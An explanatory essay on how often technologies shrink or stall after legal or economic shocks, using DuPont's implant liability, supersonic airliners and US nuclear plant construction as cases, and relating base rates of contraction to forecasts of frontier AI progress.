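# How often technologies shrink after legal or economic shocks, and what this implies for forecasts of AI

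## What does it mean for a technology to contract after a shock?

Most technologies that work and have users keep spreading until something better replaces them. Koretsky and Stegmaier's example in *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 collection of studies, is film cameras, which lost out because people preferred digital ones. A few technologies shrink earlier, after a court ruling, a ban, a licensing rule or a jump in costs. The chemical company DuPont had sold plastics to American makers of medical devices for decades, but in the early 1990s it stopped selling them for permanent implants, although the device makers still wanted to buy. Patients had sued DuPont over a jaw implant that another firm had made with a few cents' worth of its material.

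The film camera's decline does not count as a contraction caused by a shock, because users moved to something they preferred, which is substitution. DuPont's withdrawal followed a legal shock, which is a sudden rise in legal cost or risk from a ban, a licensing requirement, a court ruling or a wave of liability claims. (Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or service causes.) An economic shock is a sudden fall in demand or funding, or a sudden rise in costs.

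A technology contracts if its yearly use or output falls by at least half within ten years of a shock. It stalls if it had been growing before the shock and then doesn't grow for ten years or more. Suppose sales rose every year until a new law took effect, when they stood at 1,000 units a year. If they drop to 480 by the eighth year, the technology has contracted. If they stay between 800 and 1,000 for a decade, it has stalled. If they dip to 700 but reach a new record in the sixth year, it has done neither.

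These thresholds are a choice, since no theory sets them. A 20 percent threshold would count ordinary recessions, and a 90 percent threshold would leave few cases. Koretsky and Stegmaier's book uses a stricter definition of decline, in which production or use falls to a niche level or stops altogether. The implant case shows how much the threshold matters. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patenting of implants fell by 36 percent after 1990, relative to other medical devices. That drop is severe but less than half, and patents measure invention rather than use.

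A shock and a substitute can also both contribute to a technology's decline. The European Union phased out the incandescent light bulb from the late 2000s because it wasted energy, although many people liked its warm light. Manufacturers made LED lamps that imitated the old bulb's shape and colour, and by Koretsky and Stegmaier's account the controversy lasted until the LED met the informal standards that the bulb had set. To separate the effect of the ban from that of competition from LEDs, one has to guess what people would have bought without the ban. The apparent cause can also depend on where the history starts. The decline of British coal looks like the result of a political decision if the history begins with the government's pit closures, but like a loss of competitiveness already under way if it begins in 1925.

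### Four things that can fall separately

Use is how much people do with a technology in a year, such as passenger miles flown, doses given, or electricity generated. New production is how many units manufacturers build in that year. The two can move differently for a long time when the equipment lasts. If a country stops ordering nuclear reactors, its nuclear electricity output may not drop for a generation, because the old reactors keep running.

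Best performance is the highest level a technology can deliver at a given time, however few people use it. The top speed of airliners fell when Concorde retired in 2003, while air travel kept growing. Use can also fall while engineers keep improving the best version, provided somebody still pays them. Pass-through is the share of a shock to use or revenue that reaches spending on developing better systems. If a lawsuit cuts a firm's revenue by 40 percent and its development budget by 10 percent, the pass-through is a quarter.

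Know-how, the knowledge of how to make and run a technology, can survive a collapse in funding. This happened with cloud seeding, the attempt to make rain by releasing chemicals into clouds. The US government had paid for large projects for some 25 years when the press revealed that the military had used the technique in Vietnam. A 1977 treaty banned its military use, and federal money dried up. Small state and private projects kept the skills alive. Interest revived in the 1990s, and by 2010 Americans were seeding at least twice the area they had in the earlier peak years. Most of the know-how behind the Soviet Union's Ural computers, however, was lost. Engineers left the design team for other work or retired, little of what they knew survived on paper, and the only intact machine is in a museum.

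Koretsky and Stegmaier's book distinguishes weak decline, in which the parts, skills and purpose all survive and people could start again, from strong decline, in which people would have to reinvent what they had lost. The Ural and the light bulb both had rival technologies ready to replace them, but cloud seeding did not. This comparison covers only three cases, so it offers only a hint about recovery.

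### Why sellers leave

A seller stays in a market as long as

**price > production cost + expected legal cost per unit**

The expected legal cost is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost, including legal fees. A wave of lawsuits raises it, and so does a licensing rule, because the seller has to recover the price of the licence from the units sold. A ban with real penalties can push it above any price a buyer would pay. Economic shocks affect the other two terms. A slump in demand lowers the price, and higher material prices or wages raise the production cost.

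DuPont's case fits the condition closely. Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of its raw material, and its total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars. After the implant maker went bankrupt in 1990, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but that took ten years and cost more than $40 million. A seller can therefore have reason to leave a market without being at fault. In a survey that Galasso and Luo cite, about 60 percent of material suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of such suits as the main reason.

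Galasso and Luo put the decision into a small model. Production costs nothing extra per unit, the keenest buyer would pay 1, and at price p the share of buyers who purchase is 1 − p. With an expected legal cost of L per unit, the seller's profit is (p − L)(1 − p), which is highest at

p = (1 + L) / 2

Sales are then (1 − L) / 2. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half the buyers purchase. At L = 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter purchase. Sales have halved, which is enough for a contraction, but the supplier still makes money. At L = 1, sales reach zero and the supplier leaves, because no price both covers the risk and attracts a buyer.

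The model treats L as outside the seller's control, but a firm can often reduce it by designing a safer product. That is probably why the two large studies that Galasso and Luo review found that higher liability went with more research and patenting on average. The outcome was worse for implants because the risk fell on suppliers for which the implant business was worth about 0.005 percent of what they earned from the same materials in other industries, so they lost almost nothing by leaving. DuPont's patenting in polymers did not suffer, but the device makers downstream invented less.

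### Fixed costs and delay

A licence usually costs about the same however many units the holder sells, so it weighs most on small markets. If a hypothetical product sells for $1,000 and costs $700 to make, the holder of a $50 million licence must sell about 167,000 units to recover the licence's cost.

| Units sold under the licence | Licence cost per unit | Total cost per unit | Margin per unit |
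|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $50 | $750 | $250 |
| 200,000 | $250 | $950 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $1,200 | −$200 |

The break-even point is about 167,000 units. If sales fall below that, the seller could raise the price, but some buyers would leave and each remaining buyer would have to cover more of the licence cost. The US Congress reasoned in the same way about medicines for rare diseases. It found in the *Orphan Drug Act* that a company developing such a drug can expect small sales relative to the cost of development, and so a loss. Congress responded with a tax credit for clinical trials and seven years of protection from rival versions of the drug.

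Delay harms a project by adding interest to its debt. Suppose a builder borrows $1 billion at the start of each of five years, at 8 percent interest. When the plant is finished, the debt is about $6.3 billion. If a licensing dispute then keeps the plant shut for another five years, the debt grows to about $9.3 billion without any further construction. At 3 percent, the same delay would add about $0.9 billion instead of $3 billion. A legal shock therefore does far more damage when interest rates are high, and a history that assigns each case a single cause will miss this.

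Nuclear plants are the standard real example because they are slow to build and earn nothing until they open. At Hinkley Point C in England, the cost of capital was about two-thirds of the total, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Financing Nuclear Energy*. Dunning's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* describes a study in which delays made up 18 percent of the cost of nuclear projects since 2010.

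### Learning rates

A shock can also make a technology dearer for years afterwards by slowing the experience that brings costs down. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of aeroplanes fell in a regular way as factories built more of them. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, give the usual form of the rule. If Q is the total number of units ever built, then

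cost per unit ∝ Q^(−b)

Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Our World in Data charts the best-known case in *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled*. At a rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Most of the rates in the older literature that Way and colleagues cite are between 5 and 40 percent, while those for minerals and fossil fuels are near zero. The rate is negative when cost rises with experience, as it has lately in nuclear construction.

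Suppose an industry with a 20 percent learning rate has built 100 units and is adding 100 a year. After seven years it has built 800, which is three doublings, and the unit cost has fallen to 51 percent of its starting level. If a shock halves yearly output at the start, the industry has built only 450 units after seven years, and the unit cost has fallen to 62 percent. The product is then about a fifth more expensive than it would have been, which discourages buyers.

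That calculation assumes that building more units makes them cheaper. The economist Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that a steady fall in cost with each doubling is weak evidence for this, because costs that fall for other reasons, such as research done elsewhere, can produce nearly the same curve. If those other reasons explain most of the fall, a contraction in output would raise later costs by less than the formula implies.

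### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision making. Everyone on the team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. The similar teams were the reference class, and 40 percent was the base rate of failure. Kahneman treats such a figure as a baseline, the prediction to make when one knows only what category a case belongs to. The forecaster then adjusts it up or down using facts about the particular case.

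The hard part is choosing the reference class. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who saw that every event belongs to any number of classes. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains too few examples to give a reliable rate. For technologies after a shock, the class could be every product that had users and then met a ban, a lawsuit or a cost increase, or only the software products among them, or only those that governments also wanted for defence. In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman deferred on this question to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would probably say to take several classes and think harder if the results differ.

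A historical frequency is also a weaker basis for prediction than the share of red-haired people in a town. In Beck's example, a forecaster early in the pandemic could note that American inflation had passed 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years, or in none of the previous 30, but either figure would have been a poor guide to what came next because conditions had changed. Beck advises departing from the base rate only for a reason as strong as that change, and keeping it when in doubt.

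Such a number is especially useful to forecasters of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they commonly work by extending trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their favourite method, which is to estimate how quickly the speed-up that AI gives to programmers is doubling, then extend the trend until AI can replace the programmers. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecast that doesn't take this assumption for granted needs a probability that it holds. How often past technologies contracted after a shock can supply part of that probability. Whether a fall in use would also slow the best models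 depends on the pass-through.

Trend forecasts of AI have recently underestimated progress, whereas a shock would make them overestimate it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 were too slow. Contractions are still worth considering, because 18 months is short compared with the ten years that a contraction may take, and several technologies also progressed quickly shortly before their shocks.

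## Why did supersonic airliners disappear?

Airliner speeds rose quickly before the shocks came. The fastest propeller airliners of the 1950s cruised at about 350 miles an hour, and the first American jet airliner, the Boeing 707, raised that to nearly 600 in 1958. Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, carried passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976. The two airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003, and airliners have since flown at roughly the speed of the 707. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted airliners faster than Concorde by 2000.

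### From the first contracts to the last flight

Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty in November 1962. In June 1963, within days of Pan American taking options on the aircraft, President Kennedy announced an American competitor, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966. Its aircraft was designed to carry up to 300 people at 2.7 times the speed of sound, but the swinging wing proved too heavy and Boeing had to start again with a fixed one. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 aircraft by 1971, but Boeing had not finished a prototype. Opponents in Congress objected to the cost, the airport noise, the sonic booms and possible harm to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding and the Senate voted 51 to 46 to do the same, and Boeing did not continue with its own money.

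When Concorde first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held options on 74 aircraft. An option reserved a place in the production queue but committed the airline to very little. Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and nearly all the others followed. Only Air France and the company that became British Airways, both state-owned national airlines, went on to buy. They bought nine aircraft and took five unsold ones for a nominal sum, which gave them a combined fleet of 14. The factories built 20 in all, including test aircraft.

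The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde's passenger service began in January 1976, with flights to Bahrain and Rio de Janeiro, and expanded to Washington that May. Flights to New York began only in November 1977, because the airport's operator refused to admit the aircraft until the airlines won in court. By the end of 1982, New York was Air France's only scheduled Concorde route.

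On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal on the runway. A tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and 113 people died in the crash. Regulators grounded Concorde. Flights resumed in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks had caused a slump in air travel. In April 2003, Air France and British Airways announced they would retire the aircraft, and British Airways flew its last Concorde passengers that October.

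### The sonic boom and the overland ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its whole length. As the FAA explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), these waves merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it passes the speed of sound, so everyone along the route hears it in turn.

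By a common rule of thumb, people hear a sonic boom across a strip of ground one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of the plane's altitude. Concorde cruised above 50,000 feet, so a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would have exposed about 120,000 square miles to the boom, an area larger than Italy. The pressure rise under Concorde was about 1.9 pounds per square foot, less than a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it startled people and rattled windows because it arrived almost instantly. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed about eight times a day for six months. At the end, 27 percent of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

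The FAA attributes the 1973 ban to the backlash against sonic boom tests. Researchers at the time could not specify an acceptable boom level, so the agency banned supersonic flight except for authorised test flights. Several European countries adopted similar bans.

The ban took away most of the market because the time saved by flying supersonic is worth a high fare only on long routes with many business travellers. The busiest long routes inside the United States are entirely over land, as are most routes between Europe and Asia. The Pacific was open, but Concorde's range of about 4,500 miles was too short to fly from San Francisco to Tokyo without a stop. That left the North Atlantic. In 1979 the American airline Braniff tried flying Concorde over land, between Washington and Dallas, at just under the speed of sound, but the aircraft was often half empty and Braniff ended the service the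 following year.

### Fuel, noise and upkeep

CNN, in *United plans supersonic flights by 2029*, attributed Concorde's end to both its fuel bill and the overland restrictions, and added that its fares were well above first class. Concorde burned about 16.6 litres per passenger per 100 kilometres when full, compared with about 6.1 for an early Boeing 747. The table applies those rates to a New York–London flight and prices the fuel at the cost of crude oil, which understates the real bill.

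| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per passenger | 920 litres | 340 litres |
| Cost at $3 a barrel (early 1973) | $17 | $6 |
| Cost at $12 a barrel (early 1974) | $69 | $26 |
| Cost at $35 a barrel (1980) | $200 | $75 |

The oil shock that began in October 1973 therefore widened the gap in fuel cost per passenger from $11 to $43, and by 1980 it was about $125. Travellers already paying more than a first-class fare could afford the $43, but ordinary tourists couldn't. Flying half empty doubled the fuel cost per passenger. Expensive oil kept Concorde a luxury, but it can't explain the first big cancellations, because Pan American and TWA pulled out nine months before the oil shock. Pan American's reasons were that Concorde had a shorter range, a smaller payload and higher running costs than the new wide-bodied jets. Both airlines also pulled out before the FAA issued its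 final rule on overland flight, but the ban could still have influenced them, because the agency had proposed it in 1970 and airlines could expect it.

Airport noise rules affected Concorde less than any potential successor. Concorde was far louder on take-off than other airliners, and a dispute over access to New York delayed service on its best route by almost two years. Yet when the FAA set airport noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1978, it exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980. It also announced that it would not certify any later supersonic type that failed the noise standard then in force for ordinary jets. That condition was hard to meet because supersonic flight favours a slim engine with a fast exhaust, while a quiet take-off needs a wide engine with a slow exhaust, which adds drag at high speed.

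Noise standards for ordinary jets kept tightening, and no manufacturer could be sure what a new supersonic design would have to meet. The FAA asked for technical information in 1986, proposed limits in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994. It proposed limits again in 2020, since the only existing supersonic standards were for Concorde. The 2020 proposal would have required new supersonic aircraft to be quieter than most jets then flying, but allowed them to be louder than the newest standard for ordinary jets. The agency then worked on an international standard instead. Although nobody paid a fine, forty years of uncertainty was also a legal burden for any firm considering spending billions on a new aircraft.

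Concorde stopped flying in 2003 mainly because its fleet was so small. An airliner needs engineers who understand the design, suppliers who will make its parts, and a manufacturer responsible to regulators for its safety. Much of the cost of this support does not fall as the fleet shrinks. If it were £20 million a year, for example, a fleet of 12 would cost about £1.7 million per aircraft to support. Each Concorde also flew few hours. The busiest logged about 23,400 hours in 27 years, or fewer than 900 a year, while a long-haul jet commonly flies more than 4,000. For that Concorde, the hypothetical £1.7 million would come to nearly £2,000 per flight hour. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the design, decided in 2003 to stop supporting it. Without that support, the airlines could not have kept the aircraft certified, whatever passengers were willing to pay.

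### What Concorde earned where it was legal

Legal bans seem to be only part of the explanation, because Concorde had mixed success even over the Atlantic, where no ban applied. British Airways lost money on it in the early years, and the British government paid part of the upkeep until 1984. The airline then discovered that its passengers, many of whom did not buy their own tickets, thought the fare was higher than it was, so it raised the price to match. By most accounts, Concorde brought British Airways about £1.75 billion in revenue over its life, against about £1 billion in operating costs. Air France did worse and closed one route after another.

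British Airways' surplus of about £750 million over 27 years was respectable for seven aircraft it had bought cheaply, but it would not have paid for developing them. Estimates of the programme's cost run from £1.5 billion to £2.1 billion in 1976 money, so the surplus would have covered half at best, even before allowing for inflation. Blake Scholl, who runs the American company Boom Supersonic, argues in Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* that Concorde was a Cold War prestige project that was not designed to make money. The record of the ocean routes is consistent with that.

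The ban also raised the cost of each Concorde, because removing most routes removed most orders, and short production runs are expensive. With the 20 percent learning rate common in manufacturing, building 74 production aircraft instead of 16 would have cut the cost of each additional one by about 40 percent. More sales might also have paid for the improved model the makers had planned, with quieter engines and more range. So the Atlantic results understate what Concorde could have earned without the ban. But the larger fleet would still have burned nearly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and several of the airlines that gave up their options had long ocean routes.

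The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, faced no overland ban at home and flew between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan. Aeroflot, the state airline, ran 55 passenger flights between November 1977 and June 1978, and stopped soon after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight. Permission to fly over land was not enough to keep the aircraft in service. The case is only weak evidence about the effect of bans, because a state airline had little need to make money and the Tu-144 was unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde.

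The 1973 ban probably did more than anything else to keep the market small, and high running costs limited use even where supersonic flight was legal. The American project never had users, so its loss of funding in 1971 does not count as a contraction. The ban does not count either, because it came three years before Concorde carried a paying passenger. Concorde's use did fall to nothing within ten years of its grounding in 2000. The legal cause was a safety order that regulators lifted after about a year. The other causes were the slump in demand and the cost of upkeep.

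The top speed of airliners fell by more than half after Concorde retired, and more than 23 years later it has not recovered, although air forces never stopped flying supersonic jets. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde* (2026) gives Concorde's speed as about 1,350 miles an hour. Airliners now generally fly at 550 to 600, according to the FAA's announcement of its 2026 proposal.

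### The attempt to lift the ban

In January 2025 Boom Supersonic's XB-1, a small piloted demonstrator, flew faster than sound. On 10 February it did so without a boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and air is usually warmer near the ground. A shock wave from a high-flying aircraft therefore speeds up as it descends, which bends its path upward. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns upward before it reaches the ground.

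Sound travels faster in warmer air, so in a standard atmosphere its speed is about 660 miles an hour at cruising height and about 760 at sea level. With no wind, the boom stays off the ground as long as the aircraft flies slower than about 760 miles an hour, which is Mach 1.15 at cruising height (a Mach number is speed divided by the local speed of sound). That is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner and little more than half Concorde's speed. Wind, weather and high ground change the limit, so the crew would need good forecasts along the whole route.

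President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025 telling the FAA to repeal the ban. An agency has to change its own rule, so the order did not itself repeal the ban, though some reports treated it that way. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the FAA missed it. The FAA proposed a new rule on 30 June 2026. It would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom, whose pressure rise at the ground could be no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's.

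The FAA derived the 0.11-pound limit from two sets of measurements. One came from NASA flights using Mach cutoff, which left only a low rumble about as loud as street noise. The other came from a 1980 study of faint secondary booms from Concordes at sea, which the upper atmosphere had bent back down to New England. An operator would have to show that it could stay under the limit, and could then fly without asking permission for each route. The limit would exclude aircraft shaped to soften the boom if more than 0.11 pounds still reached the ground. NASA built the X-59 to study that approach, but the FAA judged that there was too little evidence to allow for it yet.

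The proposal covers only cruising flight. Manufacturers could not certify a supersonic airliner without separate landing and take-off standards, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). The FAA planned to propose those standards later in 2026 and to finish both rules by mid-2027. It does not expect anyone to apply for certification based on the cruise rule alone. An international committee endorsed a landing and take-off standard in February 2025, which may shorten the work.

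Changing the law does not reduce the cost of supersonic flight. Boom plans an airliner, Overture, that would fly at Mach 1.7 over water. In 2021 it expected to fly the first one in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029, and Fortune (2021) counted orders, options and letters of intent from three airlines for 80 aircraft. Concorde once had 74 options, so that count is weak evidence of eventual sales. Air France's chief executive is among those who think supersonic travel is too expensive to spread. United accounted for 50 of the 80 aircraft, and its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said on 28 October 2026 that the first Overture would not arrive in 2029, according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026).

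Governments covered Concorde's losses, but Boom plans to raise money for its airliner, Overture, by first selling the core of its engine for use in gas turbines. *Boom Year in Review 2025* reports a $1.25 billion order for 29 turbines to power AI data centres, and Scholl told an industry audience that the profits would pay for Overture's development.

Supersonic flights over the United States still needed special authorisation in August 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and apparently still did in early December, when neither rule was final. Boom had fired the engine core for the first time on 21 November (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*), but it had not yet tested a complete engine or flown an Overture.

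## Did licensing costs stop nuclear construction?

American utilities ordered 38 nuclear reactors in 1972 alone, but after 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. Orders had already collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have started the decline, though it is a common explanation. In that accident, in March 1979, a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators responded with hundreds of new safety rules.

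### Orders, cancellations and construction starts

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt of capacity, which made nuclear power cheaper there than coal. According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices, for far less than they cost to build, before General Electric ended the offer in June 1966. Later buyers had to pay the actual cost, which for plants ordered in 1967 and 1968 was two and a half to three times the first estimate.

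Nuclear plant orders still boomed in the early 1970s, partly because new air-pollution rules made coal plants look expensive. The table uses Montgomery and Quirk's counts up to 1976. Its last row also draws on *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
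| 1955–65 | 26 | 0 |
| 1966–69 | 76 | 0 |
| 1970–73 | 111 | 12 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975–76 | 7 | 16 |
| 1977–83 | 6, all by 1978 | more than 60 |

Utilities later cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 of the reactors they had ordered from 1975 on.

Construction starts fell too. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published by the US Energy Information Administration in 1986, covers 75 plants that were due to open by the end of that year. Builders started 37 of them in 1966–69, 19 in 1970–73 and 19 in 1974–77. The sample leaves out plants that utilities abandoned half-built, so starts actually fell less steeply than these counts.

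The turning point came in 1974, when energy prices had jumped and the economy was in recession. That October, a trade journal quoted by Montgomery and Quirk estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction had fallen behind schedule during the year. It attributed most of the delays to utilities' decisions to stretch out construction, by two years on average.

Utilities had good reason to delay building reactors. Electricity demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles demand in about ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 percent a year, which adds only about 30 percent in a decade. A reactor took roughly ten years to license and build, so a utility that had planned in 1972 for demand to double was heading for a large surplus.

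Utilities were also short of money. About four-fifths of them had one of the two highest credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by 1981. A Georgia utility deferred two reactors in 1973 after the state refused to let it raise its prices.

### Rules that changed during construction

A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, issued both until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

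In 1971, in a dispute over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh all of a plant's environmental effects before granting a permit or licence. The commission had to write new environmental statements for every plant not yet in operation. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the ruling affected 88 reactors, some already half-built. By October 1972, 48 plants had suffered construction delays, according to one estimate at the time.

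The average wait for a construction permit grew from 10.5 months for companies that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970. Opponents could contest a permit at a public hearing, and from 1969 they usually did. But the wait grew from 8.7 to 28.3 months even when nobody objected, so hearings can't account for most of the increase. Opponents also lengthened the wait indirectly, by winning stricter standards that applied to every applicant.

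Many of the new standards applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. In June 1971, the commission reopened the question of how to cool a reactor core in an emergency, which delayed five plants and added about $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor.

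Later plants also needed far more labour and material. A plant that started construction in 1967 took about 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt, while 16 plants due to open between 1982 and 1985 averaged 21.6 hours. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the increase to more demanding rules and quality checks, and to how utility managers responded to them.

### What delay added

The Office of Technology Assessment calculated how much interest and rising prices add to a plant's cost if it takes 12 years to build instead of eight, with no change in its design. The table shows the final cost as a percentage of the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if it were built in one night, without interest. General inflation is 7 percent in each case.

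| Interest rate | Rise in component prices above inflation | 8 years, inflation removed | 12 years, inflation removed | 8 years, money of the day | 12 years, money of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 112% | 119% | 192% | 267% |
| 12% | none | 121% | 133% | 207% | 300% |
| 12% | 2 points a year | 130% | 148% | 223% | 333% |

In the last row, four extra years raise the real cost by about 14 percent but the nominal cost by about half. Utilities had to borrow the nominal amount. Eight states also barred them from charging customers for a plant still under construction, so the debt grew until the plant opened.

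The Energy Information Administration found that the cost per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars, rose from about $700 for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of that increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment. The rest came from financing and price increases during construction.

Yet the effects of delay and extra work were hard to separate. A plant that took 1 percent longer to build had, on average, a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost, which excludes interest. Builders faced more rule changes on longer projects, and delays left crews idle and lowered morale. The statisticians could not tell how much of the link came from regulation and how much from poor management.

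### The MIT cost study

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues estimated a learning rate of −115 percent from the overnight costs of 107 American plants. This means that the cost per kilowatt rose to 2.15 times its previous level each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. At that rate, three doublings would make a plant about ten times as expensive per kilowatt.

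Costs rose for each of the four standard reactor designs that utilities had built in the largest numbers, so frequent changes of design were not hiding a fall in the cost of these four. The first plant of its kind was the cheapest in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth, whereas industry projections assumed that each doubling of construction experience would cut costs by 1 to 10 percent. Plants with the same reactor still differed in other parts, which may explain some of the increase. The learning rate cannot identify the cause, because experience, regulation and plant size all grew together.

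To look for causes, the team compared the cost of one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987, using 61 categories from a federal database. Indirect costs, which exclude the reactor and the labour and materials that go into the plant itself, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. They include head-office engineers, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

The database lists the causes as a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale, but it doesn't quantify any of them. Pielke treats the 72 percent as evidence that changing regulation drove up costs. It is partly that, but it measures which bills grew, and nobody has shown what share of those bills came from regulation.

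Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The design stayed the same until 1987, but workers installed steel about 40 percent more slowly and concrete about 50 percent more slowly. After 1987, the main cause of the increase was a new Westinghouse design with a steel shell five times as thick. The new building relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which requires a gap between the steel and the concrete, so each layer has to stand on its own.

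The team attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, another 30 percent or so to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 percent to worsening performance on site that no rule had directly required. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

The 30 percent could be too low, because the redesign also had safety aims and safety rules may have damaged morale. It also may not apply to the whole plant, since the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of the total in 1976 and 1987.

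### Regulation or demand?

The physicist Bernard Cohen called the growth of nuclear rules "regulatory ratcheting" because, in his view, regulators kept tightening them without ever loosening them. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published in 2024 by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, also blames regulation. But it argues that costs jumped twice, each time after regulators had rewritten the rules, rather than creeping up.

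By its figures, plants finished under the rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling took more than two years longer to build than earlier plants and cost about 25 percent more. Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and opened afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed besides licensing. The plants that opened after the accident were among the last that utilities had started, and utilities had deliberately slowed some of them because they no longer needed the power. The accident also frightened investors for reasons unrelated to licensing. Although almost no radiation escaped, the clean-up cost about $1 billion, of which insurance covered $300 million.

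Costs also varied too much for federal rules to be the whole explanation. Among plants due to open in the mid-1980s, Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost about $840 per kilowatt and the Shoreham plant on Long Island about $3,500, both in 1982 dollars, although both needed licences from the same commission. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager. Local politics may have mattered as well. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants.

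Coal plants offer a rough test of the demand explanation, because the same utilities were ordering them during the slowdown. From 1972 to 1983, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice as many as the coal units they cancelled. They kept planning coal plants but planned no new nuclear ones. The real cost of a coal plant had roughly tripled since the early 1970s, while that of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold. A coal plant also took 40 to 50 percent less time to build, so a utility could wait longer before estimating how much power it would need.

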